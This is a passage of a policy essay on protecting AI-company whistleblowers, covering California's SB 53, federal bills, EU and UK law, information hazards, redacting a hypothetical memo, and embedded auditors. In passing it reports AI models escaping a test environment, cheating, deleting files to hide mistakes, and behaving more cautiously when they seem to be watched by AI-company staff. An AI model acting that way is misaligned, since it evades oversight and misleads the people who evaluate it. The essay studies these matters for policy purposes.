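Almost all these rules protect only reports of lawbreaking. In the summer of 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected in an open letter that many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose routine tests show that users can talk its new model into planning and carrying out devastating cyberattacks, costing tens of millions of dollars. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards its own staff think are easy to bypass, and publicly misdescribes the test results. If a disaster followed, a creative prosecutor might find that the company had committed a crime. But an employee who took the results to a government agency before any disaster might have no protection, because nobody could say with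 confidence which law the company had broken.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a real incident that raises the same problem. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that an employee who had warned the government beforehand could not have been sure of protection.

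Federal law has long protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. Illinois and New York protect private employees who report similar dangers. California, where most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters, protected only reports of legal violations until it passed SB 53.

### California's SB 53

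SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have additional duties. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to exceed the computing threshold in January 2026, and only OpenAI was known to exceed the revenue threshold as well. Companies seldom publish their computing figures, so an employee may not be able to tell in advance whether the law covers her employer.

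A "covered employee" may report a danger even if the company has broken no law. According to FindLaw's copy of the definitions, the term means an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could include anyone who works on information security, or only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. Haugen would probably not have met an equivalent test for the Instagram research, which was outside her work.

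The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
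- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The cyberattacks that Bullock and Arnold imagine would fail this test both because the damage is in the tens of millions of dollars and because people are directing the model. LawAI adds that a model which killed hundreds of people one at a time might also fall outside the definition, because there would be no single incident.

A covered employee may take her concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, according to FindLaw's text of the main section. The developer may not prevent this by contract. If it punishes her, she only has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

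LawAI thinks SB 53 helps whistleblowers most in a less noticed way, by creating new legal duties whose violation they can report. The law bars large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and large ones must publish a safety framework. An older California statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects any employee who reports a violation of any law to a government agency. So an engineer outside the safety team can now report that her company has misdescribed its safety tests, without having to argue that investors would care. That fits what Haugen was alleging much better than securities law did.

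Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who makes a report, and report quarterly to officers and directors. The company may still be able to guess who used the channel, but the quarterly reports would leave a dated record of what the directors had heard. The judge in the Meta investors' case found that kind of record missing for most of the executives.

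Critics think the legislature conceded too much. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower section, which is a serious loss because AI companies often hire outsiders to test their models. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticises the definition of a covered employee and the lack of a proper set of remedies. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation, though an employee who sues can also win damages and legal fees.

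However, at least one change did not favor the companies. An earlier draft that LawAI examined required a risk to more than 100 people, and the final law lowered that threshold to more than 50.

SB 53 protects a covered employee from dismissal if she reports a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, even if the danger involves no violation of law. But the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only to reports of suspected violations of law, so if her report contains trade secrets, the company could still try to sue her over them. She would have a good argument that the lawsuit was itself illegal retaliation, but she might have to make that argument in court.

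### The bills before Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with senators from both parties, including Marsha Blackburn and Brian Schatz, who had taken part in Haugen's hearing. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of any company, whatever the size of its models. They could report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to deal properly with a "substantial and specific danger" to national security, public health or public safety. The bill would protect reports made to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company.

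Grassley said in his announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, that restrictive agreements were discouraging AI staff from contacting the government. Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, and no contract or arbitration clause could take those rights away.

Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labour law site OnLabor, prefers the federal bill to California's SB 53. He gives the example of an employee who learns that a chatbot is fostering emotional attachments and contributing to psychotic episodes. This would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it would count as a specific danger to public health under the federal bill. The bill would also protect the people in Bullock and Arnold's example, but it does not extend the trade secret immunity, so an employee who reported a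 lawful danger would still risk a lawsuit.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. BillTrack50 lists its last action as referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Senate Democrats blocked that bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The whistleblower language will take effect only if it is in the final text of that bill or another one.

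On 9 October 2026, three members of the House introduced a bill to protect and reward people who report violations to the Federal Trade Commission. According to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), the agency has no comprehensive programme of that kind. Such a law would suit an employee of an AI company that has misled consumers about safety but has not sold shares to the public.

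A bipartisan draft from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), which could put parts of SB 53 at risk. An override now looks less likely, because *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that none of the three main frontier AI bills in December would override stronger state laws.

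### European rules

European Union law protects whistleblowers more broadly. The 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since 2 August 2026 it has expressly covered violations of the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, which supervises the largest models for the European Commission, opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

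The directive still concerns violations of the law, but the AI Act makes more conduct illegal. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks to public health and safety. If a company's tests show a grave danger and it does nothing, it has probably broken European law, though it may not have broken any US law.

Under the directive, a whistleblower is also not liable for copying or otherwise obtaining the information unless doing so was a crime in its own right, such as hacking. Disclosing the information does not count as a breach of her confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believes that disclosure is necessary to reveal the violation, and disclosing a trade secret can be lawful on the same basis.

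She can even go to the press if she has already reported to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action, normally within three months. She can also do so if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that the authorities are likely to ignore her report or let someone punish her for it. Haugen's worry about lives at risk abroad might have qualified, but she would have had to explain why she did not try a regulator first.

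In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. It also covers disclosures to the press in exceptionally serious cases if the worker acts reasonably and not for personal gain. An employee in San Francisco on a California contract could not normally rely on the British or European rules.

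### What the recipient changes

The table applies to an employee in California in December 2026. It assumes that her employer falls under SB 53.

| Recipient | Job protection if she reports lawbreaking | Job protection if the danger breaks no law | Trade secret immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Dodd-Frank, for possible securities violations; also Sarbanes-Oxley at listed companies | SB 53, for covered employees and catastrophic risks | Yes, for a confidential report of a suspected violation |
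| Other federal or state official | California's general statute, for any violation | SB 53, but only if the recipient is California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Congress | Sarbanes-Oxley, for fraud at listed companies; otherwise less certain | Uncertain, because "federal authority" may not include Congress | Probably, if the report stays confidential |
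| Outside safety group | None under these laws | None | None, unless she is consulting a lawyer there about a suspected violation |
| Journalist | None under these laws | None | None |

Haugen's Senate testimony did more than anything else to make her documents famous, yet an employee of a privately held AI company who testified as she did could not be sure that the law protected their job. Grassley's bill would explicitly protect disclosures to members and committees of Congress.

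Sending a model's test results to an outside safety group is legally little different from sending them to a newspaper, even though the group might understand them better than any official on the list. An employee who wants technical advice would do better to start with a lawyer, who can receive trade secrets under the federal immunity and approach an agency for her.

### Criminal charges

The main federal offence is theft of trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison. The law covers anyone who "photographs" a secret, so it would apply to copying documents the way Haugen did. But prosecutors must also prove that the person meant the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. Economic espionage, which is done to benefit a foreign government, carries up to 15 years.

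These requirements separate most reporting from theft. An employee who gives a test result to a regulator is not trying to make money from the technology. Her legal position is weaker if she gives it to a newspaper, because a determined prosecutor could argue that the newspaper profits from the story. That argument looks weak if she leaked a memo about an ignored warning, but stronger if she leaked technical details that a competitor could use.

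In the best-known prosecution of an AI employee, the defendant was plainly acting for gain and never claimed to be warning anyone about a danger. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software Google uses to train AI and moved them to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China.

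More recently, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that he allegedly wanted to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology. The charges are unproven. Secretly recording other people's private conversations can be a crime whatever the reason, so a whistleblower who did this could be prosecuted even if the recording revealed something important.

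In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the main federal hacking law merely by misusing files they are allowed to open. Haugen read pages that were open to much of Facebook's staff, so she probably did not break this law. An employee of an AI company who borrowed a colleague's password or bypassed an access control would risk breaking it. Someone with a security clearance who took classified material would face much harsher laws, and the trade secret immunity would not protect them from those laws.

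### The argument over secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to restrict what their staff can take. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can fit on portable storage and may have cost enormous sums to produce. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring someone who had access to them. Developers would have less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it.

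Reformers mostly accept this and have limited their proposals accordingly. Bullock and Arnold point out that Grassley's bill protects reports to officials and within the company, but not to the media or watchdog groups. It also excludes highly speculative fears. Companies would only have to refrain from punishing people who made lawful reports, without changing their products or following new procedures.

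The reformers have the stronger argument on confidential reports to the government. A competitor gains nothing from a sealed report to a regulator, and the SEC has handled sensitive business information from whistleblowers for years. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012. The companies have a much stronger case against publishing model weights or detailed methods, which none of the main proposals would protect.

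However, the compromise assumes that officials will act on what they receive. Haugen's complaints had produced no announced SEC case after five years, and the press and Congress made her evidence matter. Officials who oversee AI may have even less power to respond. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law, that the state's emergency services office lacks clear power to make a developer change its behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. European law lets a whistleblower go public when the authorities fail to act. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill has a similar provision, so an American employee whose report goes unanswered would have to stay silent or give up most of her legal protection.

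## Information hazards, company security and proof without publication

An employee who decided to publish without legal protection would still have to consider how readers might misuse the documents. This was a small worry with the Haugen documents, apart from a few on how Facebook detected propaganda, but an AI developer's files can include material that would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network.

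The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set out to catalogue such risks without weighing them against the benefits of openness, and he thought that in many cases people should ignore the hazard.

Bostrom's categories differ in how much detail a reader needs before the information becomes dangerous. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The general idea is enough for an idea hazard, because a capable reader can work out the rest. Bostrom's example is making a bomb from nuclear fission, and he adds that just showing something is possible can make others more likely to succeed at it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a danger that is already public, which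 saves an attacker from having to search for it.

Bostrom also counts risks to a firm's intellectual property and the risk of embarrassment as information hazards, so an AI company could truthfully describe almost any leak as one. For example, a memo about a skipped safety test may be hazardous only to the executive who skipped it. He warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to doubt insiders who insist on secrecy.

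Companies have a better reason for keeping candid memos private, because staff may be less frank if they expect their words to become public. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, whose members seem to have voiced less dissent after it began publishing detailed transcripts. Meta's staff apparently also became more guarded after 2021. This is a real harm from leaks, but it differs from the harm of leaking information that could help someone build a weapon.

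### Sorting an insider's papers

The papers an AI insider might hold fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | Typical contents | Main danger if published | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision records | Memos and emails about a skipped test or a rejected warning | Usually small, once names and technical asides are out | Who knew, when they knew, and what they decided |
| Summary test scores | Passes, failures, percentages and the company's own limits | Mostly attention, since a bad score tells criminals which model to try | That a public statement about testing was false |
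| Records of what a model did | Logs of a model cheating, leaving its test environment or helping with an attack | Anything from none to severe, because some logs contain working instructions | That an incident happened |
| Technical material | Training methods, biological or hacking detail, model weights | Severe, and impossible to reverse | That a capability exists, and how the company produced it |

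One document can contain material from several groups, so an insider has to sort line by line as well as file by file. A log of a model deleting files to hide its own mistake may be harmless to publish, while a log of a successful break-in contains the method. Publishing a description of a security flaw does much less harm once the company has repaired it, but information about what makes a pathogen lethal stays dangerous because nobody can repair the biology.

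Haugen's most damaging documents about Facebook's leaders would all have belonged in the first two groups. The memo on Zuckerberg's April 2020 decision recorded his choice and the condition he attached to it, and the internal report on cross-check contained an admission that contradicted a public promise. Readers could understand both without seeing Facebook's source code. Likewise, if an AI company announces that it completed a safety test and an email shows that it skipped the test, readers need only the date, sender, recipients and decision.

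Information hazards are a much smaller barrier to accusations of this kind than they first appear, because an insider can show what executives knew and hid without taking the most dangerous files. Taking only a few pages would also help her in court, since judges have been less forgiving of employees who copied in bulk.

### What outsiders cannot check

The argument is weaker when the accusation is that the model itself is dangerous. Suppose an insider claims that a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. The insider should not publish the questions, the model's answers or the marking scheme, but a biologist checking the claim would want to read all three and compare the answers with what the person could have found in a library.

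A test score alone is a poor substitute for the documents behind it. Readers needed the slides and Facebook's notes on them, which were eventually published, to work out how few girls Instagram's "one in three" figure was based on. If an AI company's staff write that a model failed seven out of ten tests, a reader with only that score cannot tell whether the model is dangerous or the tests are too easy to fail.

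Experts would struggle with this even if they had the full records. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and notes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries about relying on the opaque judgement of outside evaluators, and her objection applies equally to an insider who asks the public to take a conclusion on trust.

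Even a carefully redacted document can create an idea hazard. A reader who learns that a model failed a test on biological weapons also learns that a model can give that kind of help. How much harm this does depends on what people already know. Developers advertise their models' abilities at launch, so a memo confirming a familiar ability adds little risk. Revealing that someone has found a way around the safeguards on a product already in use is worse, because attackers would then know that a method exists, even if the insider blacked out the details. In that case the insider should wait to publish until the company has fixed the problem, or report it confidentially.

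Redaction can also attract unwanted attention. Bostrom notes that people who notice someone hiding an idea may take the secrecy as a sign of its value. A specialist can tell what kind of word has been blacked out of a technical sentence, so removing or paraphrasing the whole sentence is often safer.

### An invented memo, line by line

Suppose an AI company announced on 20 March that its new model had passed all its pre-release safety tests. An employee has a memo that the head of testing wrote on 3 March, together with a reply from the next day. She could prepare it for publication like this:

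| Contents of the line | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From the head of testing to the chief executive and two vice presidents, 3 March | Keep, but black out the name of an assistant who received a copy | Shows who knew and when |
| The model failed the test on biological weapons | Keep | The company already publishes a list of the dangers it tests for |
| It completed 71 percent of the dangerous tasks, and the limit for release is 50 percent | Replace with "above the limit for release" | Criminals could use the exact score to compare models |
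| It corrected the testers' mistakes in a named laboratory procedure | Remove the whole sentence | Tells a would-be attacker where the model is most useful |
| The testers got past the safeguards with a particular method | Remove the whole sentence until the company has fixed the weakness, and never publish the method | Could help people misuse the model |
| These results come from one run, and a second is under way | Keep | Favours the company, so omitting it would mislead readers |
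| The head of testing recommends delaying the launch by six weeks | Keep | Shows that the executives received a specific warning |
| A vice president replies on 4 March that the date stands and that staff must leave the failure out of the public report | Keep | Shows the decision and the concealment |
| The file number and the model's internal name | Remove from the public copy, and give to investigators | Lets officials demand the original |

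A reader of the published version still learns that, 17 days before the announcement, the head of testing told three executives that the model had failed, and that one of them then ordered staff to leave the failure out of the public report. The removed lines don't affect that accusation. If the company confirms that the memo is genuine, or an investigator finds the original, there is a strong case that the company concealed the failure.

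The company might answer that the model passed on the second run. That would be a serious reply if the company released the date and the result, but it would not excuse the vice president, who gave the order before the second run had finished.

The published version is poor evidence that the model could have helped anyone make a weapon. Readers cannot see how hard the tasks were or whether 50 percent was a sensible limit. They also have to trust the employee about what she removed. She could have cut a statement that the testers used a version without the safeguards customers would get, which would make the failure much less alarming. To settle that doubt, someone with no stake in the dispute has to read the original and check whether the redactions change its meaning.

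### Access inside AI companies

The employee would first have to get hold of the memo. Haugen could browse Facebook's internal forum and open research by teams she had never worked with. Leading AI developers restrict access much more tightly. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", which limits who may know about a project. Staff developing its o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the same "tent" before discussing the model in shared parts of the office. OpenAI also kept much of its technology on computers isolated from other networks and required fingerprint scans to enter some rooms.

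Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its model weights. It also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding them. The speed limit works because the weights are large. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte file would take about 28 hours to copy, which gives security staff time to notice. A photograph of a memo would take less than a second to send at that rate. An employee who photographs a screen with her own phone does not need the company's network.

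Limits on copying therefore protect model weights much better than they protect memos, which is roughly what the public should want. But even technical files can get past them. According to US prosecutors, Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, pasted material into a note-taking application on his work laptop, then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. An AI company's main defence against a leak like Haugen's is that most employees cannot open the relevant memos.

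Companies have also become better at tracing leaks. Haugen expected Facebook's access records to identify her eventually, but somebody had to search them. In a list of cases involving AI insiders, AIWI describes a custom version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team used to look for employees who could have seen leaked information. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. Such a search can quickly reduce the number of suspects. If 40 people can open one leaked memo and 30 can open another, perhaps only two can open both.

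Restricted access also makes a document harder to authenticate. If Facebook had falsely denied that its documents were real, thousands of employees could have contradicted it. An AI company could deny a memo with less risk if only a dozen people, most of them senior, had received it. The memo's author may be the only person able to confirm that it is real, and also the first person the company suspects of leaking it.

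### Reporting in confidence

An employee who gives the invented memo to a government official does not have to redact it. The official can read the dangerous lines, demand the original from the company and question the head of testing. Federal and state laws protect some of these reports, but few governments have an office ready to handle them. Bullock and Arnold (2025) recommended a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a report about frontier AI. They argued that companies could then expect officials to protect their trade secrets, and employees would have more reason to think someone would use their information. Without one, they warned, the state might have no clear chain of command for handling a report and might ignore critical evidence.

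A secure channel is not enough, because the public still does not know what the SEC concluded about Haugen's complaints. A regulator could reduce this problem by announcing when it received a report, which records it examined and what it concluded, without releasing the documents. Outsiders would have to trust its judgement, but they could at least criticise it if it did nothing.

A company's internal reporting channel is a poor substitute for a government office when the accusation involves the company's executives. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's whistleblowing reports went through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. This is a conflict of interest, but an internal report can still leave a useful record that managers were warned.

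Some employees need advice before they know whether they have anything to report. AIWI recommends that they consult a lawyer before raising a concern even inside the company, because their legal protection depends partly on what they have signed and whom they have already told. AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. The employee with the hypothetical memo might ask whether a developer should release a model that has failed one test and is still undergoing another. She would not need to mention the company, the score or the laboratory procedure.

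This kind of advice carries almost no information hazard, and it may stop an employee from risking her career over a misunderstanding. However, the experts can answer only the question she asks. If she does not mention that the test used a version without safeguards, they may tell her that her concern is justified when it is not. Their answer would also prove nothing to anyone else, because they never saw the memo.

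### Reviewers who read the original

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has a partial solution to the problem of trusting redactions. In October 2025 it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic. Its staff read the redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained further confidential evidence in writing and in conversation, and commented on what Anthropic had removed. METR later ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions contained nothing else important to its conclusions. A reader of the invented memo would want the same kind of statement.

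METR has also disagreed with a company in public. In its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR was milder about the next report, which it had read in a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

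A company's redactions limit how much of an outside assessment the public can check. In October 2026 METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

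The unwelcome conclusion became public despite the redactions. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slower pace. But METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read that evidence differently, but outsiders cannot check without seeing it.

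Anthropic's reason for these redactions also shows why it can be hard to separate danger from commercial interest. Helping rivals catch up would cost Anthropic money, and it might push everyone to develop AI faster and less carefully. Someone who thinks such a race is dangerous can regard revealing a trade secret as hazardous. But the company benefits from secrecy whether or not disclosure is dangerous, so its own judgement of the danger should not settle the matter.

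Each reviewer is also another possible source of leaks. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. If each of *n* organisations holding a secret has the same independent chance *p* of losing it in a year, then:

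**chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each reviewer independently had, for illustration, a 2 percent chance of leaking a document, ten reviewers would bring the chance of a leak to 18 percent. The benefit of more readers could easily justify that extra risk for a decision memo, but biological detail would be much safer with one or two reviewers who have strong security.

### Auditors with employee-like access

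In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic began in October with six people from METR and cannot veto publication of their conclusions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, so it wanted outsiders to examine the information and share their reasoning.

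Embedded auditors could also look beyond the documents a whistleblower selected, which Haugen's readers could not do. An auditor who found the invented memo could look for the second test and ask the vice president about the reply. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch models during training, follow the decisions about them and talk directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledges there that the field has no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

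OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and it gives each the access that OpenAI considers necessary for a particular assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of a promise by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic.

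| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them |
| Redactions | Anthropic may remove confidential information | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions |
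| What the evaluators may disclose about redactions | That Anthropic made them, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Neither company may remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. If a whistleblower at OpenAI told Apollo that managers had skipped a test, the published report might therefore contain only a note that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. Apollo would have a better chance of proving the claim independently if she could point it to an email about the decision.

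### Haugen's case for compulsory audits

In October 2026 Haugen told Nolan that the law should require this kind of auditing across the AI industry, much as outside auditors are entitled to inspect a bank's books. She said AI companies publish far more research on their products than Facebook ever did, but she questioned whether that research reflects what happens inside the companies.

She did not support a pause. She argued that nobody had ever been able to "properly check" compliance with a prohibition, and that slowing down would let whoever refused to do so win. The first objection is in some tension with her support for auditors, whom Amodei proposed embedding partly so that outsiders could verify a slowdown. If auditors can do that, a pause becomes easier to check. Her second objection still applies to any developer that refuses to let auditors in.

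Most of the current commitments are voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies also said they would aim to have independent board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance, but they set no date for the auditors to finish their work. *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News) reports that OpenAI has backed a measure to make independent reviews compulsory. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (Transparency Coalition) describes early steps by state governments.

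Facebook's history partly supports Haugen's proposal. When the Oversight Board asked about cross-check, Facebook gave an incomplete answer. An auditor with a legal right to the company's records could have read the 2019 internal review. A right of access would have helped less with the April 2020 ranking decision, because Facebook's leaders already knew what their researchers had found. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who formerly led responsible-AI work at Meta, wants audits that can change a company's behaviour and says outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)). A law like the one Haugen proposes would therefore also have to specify who receives the auditor's report and what the company must do about a serious finding.

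### Are the auditors independent?

Auditors who work beside a company's staff may come to like them too much to criticise them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that evaluators with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks "really become part of the company". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

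But keeping auditors at a distance can make their audits less effective. Chiodo also said that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to question is no better off than one with no documents. A company could reduce the social pressure by changing the team regularly. A law could help by preventing the company from choosing or dismissing its auditors, though bank supervisors also work among the people they oversee.

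*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a harsher case against METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It takes no cash from AI companies for its services but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He suspects the money was meant to take this route but concedes he cannot prove it.

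His most practical objections are that METR has only about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is good evidence that its social ties have not silenced it. It is weaker evidence of what METR would do if a finding threatened the company's survival and Anthropic could respond by withdrawing access. A legal right of entry would address the risk of losing access, but it would not give METR more staff.

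Auditors also have to consider that a model may behave differently during an audit. Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be, even when the task was the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this was no longer visible in newer models. An auditor's tests could therefore make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use, which makes an insider's records of real incidents more valuable.

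Haugen does not expect auditors to replace whistleblowers. In an October 2026 radio interview, listed as WKNO's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026), she argued for supporting whistleblowers as a way to rein in AI. The two proposals complement each other. A team of six auditors cannot read everything that thousands of employees write, but an employee who knows about a skipped test can tell the team which file to open, and the dangerous parts of that file never have to leave the company.

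## What AI insiders have brought out so far

No insider at an AI company has released anything like the 22,000 pages that Haugen copied. Since 2024, a few have disclosed a single document or a small set, and others have warned the public without releasing any. OpenAI has dismissed five researchers over information that it has never made public. The case closest to Haugen's involved the same company and the reporter she had worked with.

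### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on an internal Meta document titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". In more than 200 pages, it set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. One rule allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another allowed it to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

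Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It deleted the passages on romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they had been errors that conflicted with company policy. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day. By the end of the month, 44 attorneys general had written to Meta and other AI companies about children's safety, and Meta had said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

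An approved rule is stronger evidence than most of what Haugen copied, because it is a decision. Facebook's usual objection in 2021, that the source had picked unrepresentative pages, is also weak against a rule, unless another rule overrode it. Stone said Meta had clear policies against sexualised role-play between adults and minors, which does not explain how the examples passed review. Reviewers may have approved the 200 pages without reading each one closely.

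Outsiders could also test Meta's chatbots themselves, whereas nobody outside Facebook could have rerun its ranking experiments in 2021. In April 2025, while still at the *Journal*, Horwitz had reported that the chatbots would hold sexual conversations with test accounts registered to minors, and Meta had dismissed the tests as manufactured. The leaked rules made that dismissal much harder to accept.

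Reuters did not name its source, and what happened to that person is not publicly known. Once Meta confirmed the document, the source did not need to testify.

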